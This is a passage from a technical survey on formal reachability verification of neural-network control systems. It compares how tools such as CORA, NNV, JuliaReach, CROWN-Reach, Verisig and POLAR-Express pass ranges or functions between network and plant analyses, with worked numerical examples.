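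Researchers disagree about whether CORA passes a range or a function. Wang and colleagues list it as a range tool. They accept that a polynomial zonotope is a polynomial representation, but point out that its variables are not the flow map's variables, the initial state and time, so it does not meet their definition of a functional over-approximation.

CORA's developers emphasise that shared factors preserve the link between states and commands. In the 2022 paper, Kochdumper and colleagues compute the set of commands from the set of states, then combine the two into one set for the plant solver. The usual method is the Cartesian product, which pairs every element of one set with every element of the other. Kochdumper and Althoff's earlier definition of this product for polynomial zonotopes gave all factors in the result new identification numbers, which cuts any link between the two sets,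 but the 2022 version keeps the existing numbers.

The scalar loop shows how much depends on this detail. Let the state be α, with α between −1 and 1, and let the command be −α + 0.01β. If the product renames the factors, the α in the command becomes a separate quantity, and the bound grows by about 1.5 per period. If the names survive, the state after one period is

α + 0.5(−α + 0.01β) = 0.5α + 0.005β

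The β in this expression also stays linked to the next command, so the error follows the better recurrence, 0.5r + 0.005. Kochdumper and colleagues count this as an advantage over Taylor models, whose remainders they found to grow rapidly.

An earlier paper, *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, bears on the objection about variables. In it, Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019) proved that the factors in CORA's reachable set still identify the starting state. An analyst can fix the factors at the values for one starting state, and the resulting subset is guaranteed to contain every state reachable from there. In their example, an oscillator with two variables starts in a small box. After one second, the first variable ranges from 0.13 to 1.25 across the whole computed set. Fixing the factors at 0.5 and 0.4, the values for the starting state (−0.9, 1.08), narrows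 that range to between 0.90 and 1.00.

Wang and colleagues prove a very similar theorem for POLAR-Express: substituting a starting state into the Taylor model gives a box that contains the true state. If the initial set is a box, each factor is one initial variable, shifted and rescaled to [−1, 1]. A polynomial in the factors is then a polynomial in the initial state, so the two choices of variables differ only in notation.

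Their objection is stronger later in a run. When CORA restructures a set, it adds factors that stand for accumulated error and have no counterpart in the initial state. Order reduction also moves some dependent terms into the independent part, which removes their link to the initial state. A Taylor model loses information in a similar way when terms are moved into its remainder. The 2019 theorem also covers only the plant, and the later paper added a network.

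CORA's experimental results don't fit the range label well. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, CORA proved or disproved the property in 25 of the 29 cases, against two for the baseline that passed only ranges. Three of the 25 are doubtful because they come from a problem on which CORA's simulations and sets both differed from those of the other tools. Even without them, CORA performed much more like a tool that passes functions. It perhaps best fits the description of a range approach in architecture, because its separate analyses exchange sets, but those sets carry much of the information a function would.

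JuliaReach is just as hard to classify. Wang and colleagues call it a range tool, while Jafarpour and colleagues call it functional. Both labels can seem right because, as Kochdumper and colleagues explain, JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant but loses dependencies when it encloses them in zonotopes for the network.

Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, look at where dependencies are lost instead of using the classification. This often happens at the switch from one tool to another. To preserve them, they give every uncertain quantity a permanent name, much like the identification numbers of CORA's factors. If both analyses use the same names, even an ordinary zonotope can carry a linear function.

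Only some set types can preserve this link. According to the 2019 paper on dependencies, boxes, support functions and polyhedra stored as inequalities have no parameters that could identify an individual point. Zonotopes, Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes have such parameters and can preserve the link through linear maps, sums, Cartesian products and quadratic maps, though whether a given tool does so depends on the implementation.

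An analyst can use the scalar loop to test whether a tool passes a range or a function. The test works in any tool that supports ReLU and sample-and-hold. The analyst enters the two-neuron network and the plant dx/dt = u, then checks the width of the set after each period. If the width grows by half every time, the tool is passing a range, even if its documentation describes the method differently.

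## Range approaches: NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and bound propagation with a plant solver

A range approach can lose precision when the network analysis and the plant solver exchange sets. The loss depends on the type of set and on how the analysis treats each neuron.

### Enclosing one neuron with a zonotope

A zonotope passes exactly through the weighted sums in each layer, so all the error comes from the activation function, such as ReLU, applied to each sum.

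For a ReLU neuron, even that step is exact if the neuron's input can only be positive, when the output equals the input, or only negative, when the output is zero. The difficult case is an input that can have either sign. Suppose x lies in [−1, 3]. The graph of the ReLU is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to the point (3, 3). The line joining its two ends, 0.75x + 0.75, lies above the graph, and the parallel line through the origin, 0.75x, lies below it. The output therefore satisfies

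ReLU(x) ∈ 0.75x + 0.375 ± 0.375

For any input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the slope is u/(u − l), and both the shift and the error are −lu/(2(u − l)). In the zonotope, the program scales the neuron's coordinate by the slope, shifts it, and adds one new generator for the error. It keeps the old generators, so the output remains linked to x. The main drawback is that the strip is too wide. At x = −1 it reaches down to −0.75, although a ReLU never gives a negative output.

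The errors add up from neuron to neuron. The two-neuron controller u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) equals −x exactly. With x in [−1, 3], the zonotope rule gives an error of up to 0.375 for each neuron, so the result is −x ± 0.75. The computed commands range from −3.75 to 1.75 instead of the true −3 to 1.

### Star sets

A star set allows more shapes than a zonotope. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it by an anchor c, generators v₁, …, vₘ and a list of linear inequalities:

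{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q }

A zonotope is a star set whose inequalities only keep each α between −1 and 1. With other inequalities, a star set can describe any bounded polyhedron. An affine map changes only the anchor and the generators, cutting the set along a flat boundary adds one inequality, and both operations are exact.

They are also sufficient to compute the outputs of a ReLU network. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes the exact algorithm. At each neuron whose input x can have either sign, the algorithm splits the star at x = 0. It leaves the part with x ≥ 0 unchanged and sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the other part. If the input set is a bounded polyhedron, the union of the final stars is exactly the set of outputs. The same approach works for other piecewise linear activation functions,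 but for curved ones such as the sigmoid or tanh, star sets can only enclose the outputs.

Every cut can double the number of stars, so 20 undecided neurons could produce about a million. The approximate method, described in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), avoids the cuts by introducing a new coefficient for the neuron's output and confining it to a triangle. For x in [−1, 3], the output y must satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75. This triangle has half the area of the zonotope's strip. However, finding the range of each neuron's input requires linear optimisation, because the coefficients no longer vary independently. A third method, the relaxed star, uses a looser set to reduce computation.

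Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, compared these methods on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. For one safety property, zonotopes proved 2 networks safe in 3 s and approximate stars proved 29 in 52 s. Exact stars took 1,371 s to prove 42 safe and find violations in the other three. When there is a violation, the exact method can also return every input that leads to one.

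### Linear bound propagation

CROWN bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The program starts at the output and works backwards. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU in the last layer with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. It then writes each ReLU's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The lines depend on the range of each neuron's input, which the program finds by running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. For a ReLU with input x in [−1, 3], the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75 as before, but the lower line can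 be αx for any α between 0 and 1. α-CROWN searches for good values of α. α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound, which splits the input box and bounds the parts separately, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor (GPU).

The slope that gives the tightest output range can be a poor choice for the closed loop. For example, suppose the plant dx/dt = u is steered by the two-neuron controller with a control period of 0.5, and the state again starts in [−1, 3]. At the end of the period, the state is x + 0.5u, which equals 0.5x and lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. The table compares the results from each enclosure of the network.

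| Enclosure | Command at state x | Command range | Next state, from the range alone | Next state, from the command as a function of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −x | −3 to 1 | −2.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Zonotope | −x ± 0.75 | −3.75 to 1.75 | −2.875 to 3.875 | −0.875 to 1.875 |
| Approximate star | set by two triangles | −3 to 1 | −2.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| CROWN, lower slopes 0 | between −0.75x − 0.75 and −0.25x + 0.75 | −3 to 1 | −2.5 to 3.5 | −1 to 3 |
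| CROWN, lower slopes 1 | between −1.75x − 0.75 and −1.25x + 0.75 | −6 to 2 | −4 to 4 | −0.5 to 1.5 |

With lower slopes of 0, CROWN computes the exact command range, but its bound on the next state is no smaller than the starting set. With slopes of 1, its command range is twice as wide as the true range, but its bound on the next state is exact. A verifier that optimises the slopes only for the command range can therefore choose slopes that give a looser bound on the next state.

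In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) insert CROWN's linear bounds into the plant's equation, then maximise the next state over all current states, rather than passing only a range to the plant. With the initial set split into parts, their method reduced over-approximation by a factor of 5 and computing time by a factor of 150 compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimisation.

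They mainly treat linear plants in discrete time. Li and colleagues, also working in discrete time, go further and bound the plant and network together as a single function. Neither method by itself gives a flowpipe for a differential equation, because the sets do not cover the time between readings.

### α,β-CROWN with Flow*

The baseline that Wang and colleagues tested gives Flow* only an interval for each command. Even if that interval were exact, the next state in the table would range from −2.5 to 3.5 instead of −0.5 to 1.5.

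Flow* keeps a Taylor model of the plant throughout, so the loss occurs only at the interface between the two programs. CROWN-Reach, a functional approach, passes the linear bounds themselves to Flow*.

### NNV

NNV is a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University. Its closed-loop analysis goes back to *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, in which Tran, Cai and colleagues used star sets for both the network and the plant.

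This works well for a linear plant because the state and the command are star sets with the same coefficients α, so each command stays linked to the state that produced it. In the scalar loop, if the state is α and the command is −α, the next state is correctly computed as 0.5α. With a ReLU network and a discrete-time linear plant, NNV can compute the exact reachable set at every reading. For a continuous-time plant, it computes an over-approximation.

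For a nonlinear plant, NNV uses CORA, whose plant solver works with zonotopes. A zonotope cannot represent a star's extra inequalities, so NNV has to simplify the set. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, point out that this conversion loses dependencies. NNV's network and plant analyses therefore work much better separately than together. CORA can preserve these dependencies when it analyses both the network and the plant, but NNV uses it only for the plant.

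Tran and colleagues tested a linear and a nonlinear plant on a version of the cruise-control problem in which the front car starts 59 to 62 m ahead and brakes harder, with a command of −5. With the linear plant and a front car starting at 29 to 30 m/s, NNV proved in 9.6 s that the rear car keeps a safe distance. It found violations when the front car started below 27 m/s. With air drag added, every case was unsafe, and analyzing the first case took about 346 s.

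Tran and colleagues call this result surprising and note that they had trained the network on the linear plant. NNV reports a violation only if it occurs in one of 1,000 random simulations, so these verdicts do not come from loose reachable sets. Still, drag lowers a car's steady acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s, and it slows both cars, so the reversal seems large for an effect of drag.

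NNV 2.0 added support for plants modelled as hybrid automata. NNV3, from September 2026, mostly extends the analysis of standalone networks to video, graphs and uncertain weights. In their paper on NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues list no new class of plant. Their method for uncertain weights could suit a controller with rounded weights on a small chip, but they tested it on an image classifier and do not yet model fixed-point arithmetic.

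NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode, which samples the network instead of enclosing its output. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), this mode scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. It is therefore unsuitable when an analyst needs a proof.

### CORA's network analysis

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, so it needs no conversion between set types. At each neuron, it replaces the activation function with a polynomial, where the zonotope rule uses a line, and adds an independent generator for the error.

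A quadratic shows the benefit. For x in [−1, 1], the linear rule gives the ReLU as 0.5x + 0.25 with an error of 0.25. The quadratic

0.5x + 0.5x² + 0.0625

has an error of at most 0.0625, a quarter as much. In the two-neuron controller, both neurons contribute the same term 0.5x² with opposite signs. A polynomial zonotope stores x as a shared factor, so these terms cancel, leaving −x ± 0.125. The linear rule gives −x ± 0.5.

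Higher-degree polynomials need more computation. If every layer uses quadratics, the degree doubles at each layer and reaches 32 after five, and the number of generators grows with it. CORA therefore lets the user cap the number of generators, as in an example in the manual by Althoff and colleagues that sets the cap at 1,000, and reduces the set when it exceeds the cap. The user also chooses how CORA finds the polynomials, for instance by regression or Taylor expansion.

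CORA can automatically refine the enclosures of individual neurons, according to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). This refinement reduces the error added in the network, but it cannot restore dependencies that order reduction has already removed, and the next control period starts from the reduced set.

The 2026 version adds a stronger verifier for networks on their own. It needs a property of the network's output, which it uses to decide how to refine the input set until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In a closed loop, the property usually concerns the plant's state, so this verifier does not replace the reachability analysis.

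### JuliaReach

JuliaReach, a set of packages for the Julia language, uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Converting each set to the other type in every period would soon make the result useless. Schilling and colleagues avoid half of the problem by never converting the plant's state back. Their algorithm starts with a Taylor model of the initial states and repeats these steps in each control period:

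1. Convert a copy of the state's Taylor model to a zonotope.
2. Apply any preprocessing, push the zonotope through the network, and apply any postprocessing. The result is a zonotope that contains all the commands.
3. Reduce this zonotope to a form that a Taylor model can represent exactly, and convert it.
4. Join the commands to the original Taylor model of the state, as extra variables with derivative zero.
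5. Compute the plant's flowpipe over one control period.
6. Evaluate the result at the next reading, drop the command variables, and keep the Taylor model of the state for the next pass.

Schilling and colleagues illustrate the first step with a Taylor model in two variables, each between −1 and 1:

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²
p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂²

The linear terms become generators without error. The term 0.6x₁² lies between 0 and 0.6, so the program replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3, and it treats 0.6x₂² the same way. The zonotope has centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). A remainder would widen the last two generators.

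The last two generators form a box, and there are as many generators before them as there are variables. Schilling and colleagues call such a zonotope structured. It converts exactly to a Taylor model, with the first two generators as linear terms and the box as the remainder, but the conversion does not recover the original quadratic terms. JuliaReach keeps the original Taylor model, which preserves the relations among the state variables. Rebuilding the state from the zonotope would replace a curved set with a wider, straight-sided one in every period.

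The published construction gives the commands their own variables, so the plant solver has no record of which state produced which command. If this reading is correct, the state range in the scalar loop would grow by 75 per cent per period, because the zonotope rule widens the command range to 1.5r and the solver adds half of that to r. Schilling and colleagues say their method preserves most dependencies between control cycles, which describes the relations among state variables better than the link between state and command.

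### TMJets and the 2021 experiments

JuliaReach's plant solver, TMJets, writes the solution as a polynomial in time whose coefficients are polynomials in the starting state. For example, if x is the starting state, the solution (2x − 0.5x²)t + x becomes 3x − 0.5x² at t = 1. The user sets the order in time (`orderT`), the order in the starting state (`orderQ`) and an absolute tolerance (`abstol`). TMJets uses interval arithmetic to keep the result sound.

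Schilling and colleagues tested the method on a laptop with problems from the 2021 competition, and JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse all of them. The hardest property to prove was that the wheeled vehicle reaches a small box within 10 s, because it arrives only at the last moment. In a single run, three of the four state variables ended inside the target, but the lower bound of the fourth fell just outside. Splitting the initial set into 24 boxes solved the problem in 93 s, about 4 s per box.

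The paper compares JuliaReach with Sherlock, which approximates the network with a polynomial and uses Flow* for the plant:

| Problem | State variables | Commands | Sherlock, seconds | JuliaReach, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle | 4 | 2 | 526 | 93 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 1 | 30 | 2,040 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | failed after 6 | 4 |
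| Airplane | 12 | 6 | failed after 169 | 29 |

Sherlock requires a ReLU at the network's output, so Schilling and colleagues modified the controllers for the last four problems. The modified controllers do not satisfy the original properties, so those results compare only speed and tightness. On the double pendulum, Sherlock's sets diverged after seven control periods even when each dimension was split into 30,000 pieces. On the cart, JuliaReach was much slower because its zonotopes were too coarse and it had to split the initial set many times.

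### RINO and immrax

RINO represents the plant's motion with interval Taylor series, which are polynomials in time with intervals as coefficients. They show how the state changes over time but not how it depends on the starting state. For dx/dt = −x with x₀ in [0.9, 1.1], a second-order series is

[0.9, 1.1] − [0.9, 1.1]t + [0.45, 0.55]t²

At t = 0.1, direct evaluation gives a range of 0.7945 to 1.0155 before adding the remainder. The Taylor model of the same order in time gave a narrower range, 0.8143 to 0.9956, even with the remainder included, because it treats x₀ as the same number in every term. RINO also accepts only networks with differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

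immrax replaces the set computation with a single trajectory of a larger system, called an embedding system. In the interval version, each state variable has two equations, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. A trajectory can cross the lower bound only from a state that lies on it, so the equation for that bound needs to consider only those states. Take the plant dx/dt = u with a controller that CROWN bounds as −x ± 0.01. The bounds a and b then follow

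da/dt = −a − 0.01,  db/dt = −b + 0.01

The bounds shrink from ±1 to about ±0.017 after 5 time units. If immrax passed only the range of the commands, they would grow to about ±150.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe a second version that uses polytopes instead of boxes and linearises the system around one central trajectory. It runs CROWN with the same slope for the upper and lower bounds, as in the zonotope rule. Both versions use JAX, a Python library that runs numerical code on GPUs and computes derivatives automatically, so a developer can also use the bounds to train a controller. Both versions apply only to continuous feedback.

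## Functional approaches: from Sherlock and Verisig to POLAR-Express and CROWN-Reach

In each control period, a functional approach needs a Taylor model of the network, which consists of a polynomial that approximates the network over the current states and an interval that bounds the error. The tools differ in how they find the polynomial and how they prove the error bound. Sherlock and ReachNN treat the whole network as one function of its inputs, while most later tools work through it neuron by neuron.

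### Sherlock: fitting a polynomial and bounding its error

Sherlock originally computed the output range of ReLU networks. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, extended it to produce polynomials. Their motivating example is the cart on a spring with a rotating weight, steered by a network of 300 neurons. When they passed only ranges between Sherlock and Flow*, the enclosure became too large after two control periods, but with polynomials the analysis continued past 20 periods.

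In each control period, Sherlock takes four steps:

1. Sample points from a box around the current states, run the network on them, and fit a polynomial by least squares. Dutta and colleagues used degree 2 in all their tests.
2. Replace the polynomial with linear pieces, each valid on its own small box, that stay within a tolerance ε of it.
3. Find the largest and smallest difference between the network and the linear pieces.
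4. Widen this range by ε on both sides. The result is the remainder.

The fit in the first step uses only finitely many points, so the proof has to come from the other three steps. Sherlock uses linear pieces because comparing the network with the polynomial directly is a nonlinear optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, which solvers can't handle even for tiny networks. With linear pieces, the problem consists of linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables, one for each ReLU and one for each piece. Solvers for such mixed-integer linear problems are much more capable.

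For the cart, with a starting box 0.1 wide in each of the four state variables, the fitted polynomial was

p = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + (quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001)

with an error of at most about 0.018. The linear terms vary by 0.43 across the box. A range approach would have to treat nearly all of that variation as unknown, whereas Sherlock leaves an interval only 0.036 wide.

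The number of inputs matters most in the second step. With ten intervals per variable, a grid has 100 boxes for two variables and a million for six. Dutta and colleagues reduce this by splitting the polynomial into a sum of smaller ones. A term of degree 2 involves at most two variables, so the program never grids more than two at a time. This probably explains how they could test systems with up to 17 state variables, although Wang and colleagues later wrote that methods of this type cannot handle more than a few dimensions. The optimisation in the third step still takes a lot of computation, since in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

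### ReachNN: Bernstein polynomials and sampling

Sherlock's optimisation relies on the ReLU being piecewise linear. ReachNN, by Huang and colleagues, also accepts sigmoid and tanh networks, and networks that mix activation functions. It uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the values of a function at evenly spaced points. For a function f on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

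B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, …, d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. B(x) is a weighted average of the sampled values, and the weights shift towards the right-hand points as x increases. The formula uses no derivatives, so the kink in a ReLU causes no difficulty. For a network with several inputs, ReachNN samples a grid of points and multiplies the weights for each input.

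The error bound requires a Lipschitz constant of the network, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. ReachNN bounds it layer by layer, from the size of the weights and the steepest slope that the activation function can have on the layer's inputs. It then divides the input box into cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each cell. No point in a cell is further from the centre than half the cell's diagonal, and each of the two functions can change by at most L times that distance. The error anywhere is therefore at most

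(largest difference at a centre) + L × (diagonal of a cell)

The second term shrinks only if the cells get smaller. To keep it below a chosen δ for a network with m inputs, ReachNN divides a side of width w into Lw√m/δ parts, rounded up. The table shows the result for L = 10, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Inputs | Parts per side | Sample points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | 20,164 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion |
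| 6 | 245 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The polynomial grows quickly too. With degree 3 in each input, it has up to 16 terms for two inputs and 4,096 for six.

Even with two inputs, the sampling takes a long time. On one problem with a ReLU network, ReachNN needed 3,184 s and Sherlock 41 s. The polynomials were much more accurate than ReachNN could prove. On another two-variable problem, Huang and colleagues used dense sampling to estimate the true errors at about 10⁻¹² for a ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for a sigmoid and a tanh network, but ReachNN could only prove bounds between 0.009 and 0.02. A large Lipschitz constant makes the bounds worse. For a pendulum controller with a constant of 874.5, the error bound was too large to be useful by the tenth control period.

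### Verisig: the network as a hybrid automaton

*Verisig*, which dates from the same period, avoids sampling altogether. It relies on a property of the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is σ(1 − σ). To find σ(x) for a given x, let an artificial clock s run from 0 to 1 and solve

dg/ds = x · g(1 − g), starting from g = ½

The solution is g(s) = σ(sx), so g equals σ(x) when the clock reaches 1. For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The equation dg/ds = x(1 − g²) with g(0) = 0 likewise gives tanh(x).

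A solver for differential equations can therefore evaluate a neuron. Verisig turns a network with L layers of N neurons into a hybrid automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, an x and a g for each neuron. Within a mode, the equations compute one layer's activations. When the automaton jumps to the next mode, the reset rule computes the next layer's weighted sums from the values of g and returns g to its starting value. The plant's state stays constant during this process because the model assumes that the network computes instantly.

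Flow* analyzes the combined automaton as it would any other model. The translation is exact, so all the error comes from Flow*, whose Taylor models also track how the command depends on the state. Verisig's running time grows linearly with the number of layers. In tests by Verisig's developers, a mixed-integer method that approximates each sigmoid by linear pieces was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

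Verisig cannot handle ReLU networks, because the ReLU does not satisfy a differential equation of this kind. It also has to solve a differential equation for every neuron in every control period, just to evaluate a function with a known formula. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the sigmoid with a Taylor series and a worst-case bound on its error.

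### Verisig 2.0: Taylor models through every neuron

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, built a complete tool on this idea. The tool starts with a Taylor model of the network's inputs and does the following for each neuron:

1. Form the weighted sum of the incoming Taylor models.
2. Bound its range by an interval.
3. Expand the sigmoid or tanh around the interval's midpoint, and bound the error with Taylor's theorem.
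4. Substitute the weighted sum into this expansion, using Taylor model arithmetic.

The activation function has only one input, so the expansion stays simple however many inputs the network has. The method requires no sampling. Ivanov and colleagues applied it to networks with up to 21 inputs, which were distance readings from a small racing car.

The disadvantage is that the remainder can grow at every layer. When the program squares a weighted sum, for example, it multiplies the old remainder by the range of the polynomial. It bounds that range with a box, which fits badly if the set is slanted. Verisig 2.0 reduces this error with QR preconditioning, which Flow* also uses for the plant. Verisig 2.0 splits the linear part of the Taylor model into a rotation and a triangular matrix, passes only the rotation through the activation function, and recombines the parts.

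The second remedy is shrink wrapping. When a remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 per cent of the Taylor model's total range, Verisig 2.0 puts a box around the whole set and introduces a new variable for each side. The set becomes slightly larger, but the new Taylor model has no remainder because the old error is now part of the polynomial, where it can cancel. In the scalar loop with dx/dt = u, for example, the new variable would appear with opposite signs in the state and the command, so the state's error would no longer grow by half in every period. But the program loses the relations among the state variables at that moment, and the polynomial describes later states as a function of the new box instead of the original initial state.

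Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so Verisig 2.0 can process them in parallel. For a controller with two layers of 200 neurons, going from one core to 40 cut the time from 4,311 s to 1,241 s. Ivanov and colleagues report that Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores is up to 21 times faster than the original Verisig and up to 268 times faster than ReachNN*, a later version of ReachNN that runs on a GPU. On one core, the speed-ups for the two problems with these maximum values fall to about 5 and 161 times.

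### POLAR-Express: two kinds of polynomial

POLAR-Express, by Wang and colleagues, also passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, but it accepts any continuous activation function, including ReLU. It builds on an earlier prototype, POLAR.

POLAR-Express can approximate each neuron's activation function with either a Taylor expansion or a Bernstein polynomial. It avoids ReachNN's sampling problem by approximating one neuron at a time. Because the activation function has one input, the number of samples needed for the error bound grows only in proportion to the required precision. POLAR-Express took 0.17 s on what appears to be the same ReLU problem that took ReachNN 3,184 s, though the two ran on different computers.

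**Choosing after composition.** The obvious way to choose between two polynomials is to take the one with the smaller error. Wang and colleagues show with a sigmoid why this can be wrong. Their two candidates are

p₁ = 0.5 + 0.25x − 0.02083x³, with remainder [−0.000079, 0.000192]

p₂ = 0.5 + 0.24855x − 0.004583x³, with remainder [−0.000242, 0.000242]

The first has the smaller remainder. But in a network, x is itself a Taylor model with an error, in this case

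x = 0.1y − 0.1y² + [−0.1, 0.1], with y between −1 and 1

The incoming error of 0.1 is hundreds of times larger than either remainder, so the result depends mostly on how much each polynomial scales that error. The linear term of p₁ turns it into 0.025, and that of p₂ into 0.0249. The cubic terms add a little more, and p₁ has the larger one. The remainder after substitution is about ±0.0257 for p₁ and ±0.0252 for p₂, so p₂ gives the tighter result even though it looked worse before substitution.

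Wang and colleagues print a remainder of about ±0.047 for p₁, which does not follow from the numbers they give and would make the difference much larger. Their conclusion still holds, but the gain in this example is only about 2 per cent. POLAR-Express therefore substitutes the incoming Taylor model into both polynomials and keeps whichever result has the smaller remainder.

**Symbolic remainders.** Each layer's weights transform the incoming errors, and boxing the errors at every layer causes the wrapping effect. Suppose two errors e₁ and e₂ each lie within ±0.1. One layer forms their sum and difference, and the next layer forms the sum and difference of those. The results are 2e₁ and 2e₂, which lie within ±0.2. Boxing the errors after the first layer gives bounds of ±0.2 there and ±0.4 after the second. With boxing at every layer, each further pair of such layers would double the ratio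 of the computed bound to the true one.

POLAR-Express avoids this with symbolic remainders, which Flow* also uses for the plant. POLAR-Express stores each layer's new error with the product of the later layers' matrices and boxes the result only at the network's output. Each matrix combines a layer's weights with the linear coefficients of its activation polynomials. The nonlinear terms still go through interval arithmetic. At each new layer, the tool has to update the stored products for all earlier layers, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. It would grow linearly if the tool boxed the errors at every layer. Most controllers in this field have only a few layers, so the extra work is usually acceptable.

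**The ReLU rule.** For an input range [a, b], the rule has three cases:

- If a ≥ 0, the output is x, without error.
- If b ≤ 0, the output is 0, without error.
- Otherwise, compute the Bernstein polynomial p of the ReLU on [a, b], shift it down by p(0)/2, and use ±p(0)/2 as the remainder.

The third case works because the ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. A Bernstein polynomial of a convex function never lies below the function. For the ReLU, the gap is widest at x = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the gap is therefore p(0). Shifting the polynomial down by p(0)/2 centres the error around zero.

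On [−1, 1] at order 2, the sample points are −1, 0 and 1, where the ReLU equals 0, 0 and 1. Only the last value contributes, so

p = ((x + 1)/2)²

This gives p(0) = 0.25. After the shift by 0.125, the Taylor model is

0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125, with remainder [−0.125, 0.125]

The error reaches its limit at three points. At x = 0 the polynomial is 0.125 too high, and at −1 and 1 it is 0.125 too low.

The earlier POLAR used the sampling bound for ReLU as well. It did not shift the polynomial, so its remainder in this example would be at least ±0.25. In one test with a ReLU controller, the new rule gave tighter flowpipes and cut the running time from 7.1 s to 1.8 s.

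Raising the order helps less than one might expect:

| Order on [−1, 1] | p(0) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | ±0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | ±0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | ±0.125 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | ±0.094 |
| 10 | 0.123 | ±0.062 |

Order 1 gives the same result as the zonotope rule. Order 3 produces the same polynomial as order 2, so the extra sample point doesn't improve the approximation. A Bernstein polynomial needs order 10 to beat the ±0.0625 error of the quadratic from the CORA example. But the Bernstein rule needs no fitting and no search for the largest error.

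In the two-neuron controller u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), the quadratic terms cancel, leaving −x ± 0.25. With a control period of 0.5, the bound on the next state is ±0.625. The true bound is ±0.5, and passing only the command range gives ±1.5.

POLAR-Express also carries Taylor models through the preprocessing and postprocessing around the network. In a spacecraft docking problem, for example, preprocessing rescales the positions and velocities and computes the speed and a position-dependent speed limit. Postprocessing applies a tanh to keep the thrust within bounds. If these steps branch into cases, as a lookup table does, POLAR-Express uses the domain contraction that Flow* applies to guards.

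Analyzing the network can take longer than analyzing the plant. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons, the network analysis took 809 s on one thread and 317 s on 12, while the plant analysis took roughly 200 s in both cases. On small networks, multi-threading can slow the analysis down because managing the threads takes longer than the computation.

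### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds and branch and bound

CROWN-Reach comes from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it has four parts: CROWN-type bound propagation for the network, Flow* for the plant, branch and bound on the initial set, and a sampling-based search for violations. It symbolically combines the network's linear bounds with the plant's Taylor models, so each command becomes a function of the state and, after substitution, of the initial state.

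This combination involves a choice, because CROWN bounds the network's output with two lines, one above and one below, while a Taylor model uses only one polynomial. For the two-neuron controller with x in [−1, 3] and lower slopes of 0, CROWN places the command between −0.75x − 0.75 and −0.25x + 0.75. The line midway between them, −0.5x, needs an error of ±1.5 to cover both. The next state then lies between −1.5 and 3, which is wider than the starting range. If CROWN has to use the same slope above and below, it gives the same result as the zonotope rule, −x ± 0.75, and the next state lies between −0.875 and 1.875.

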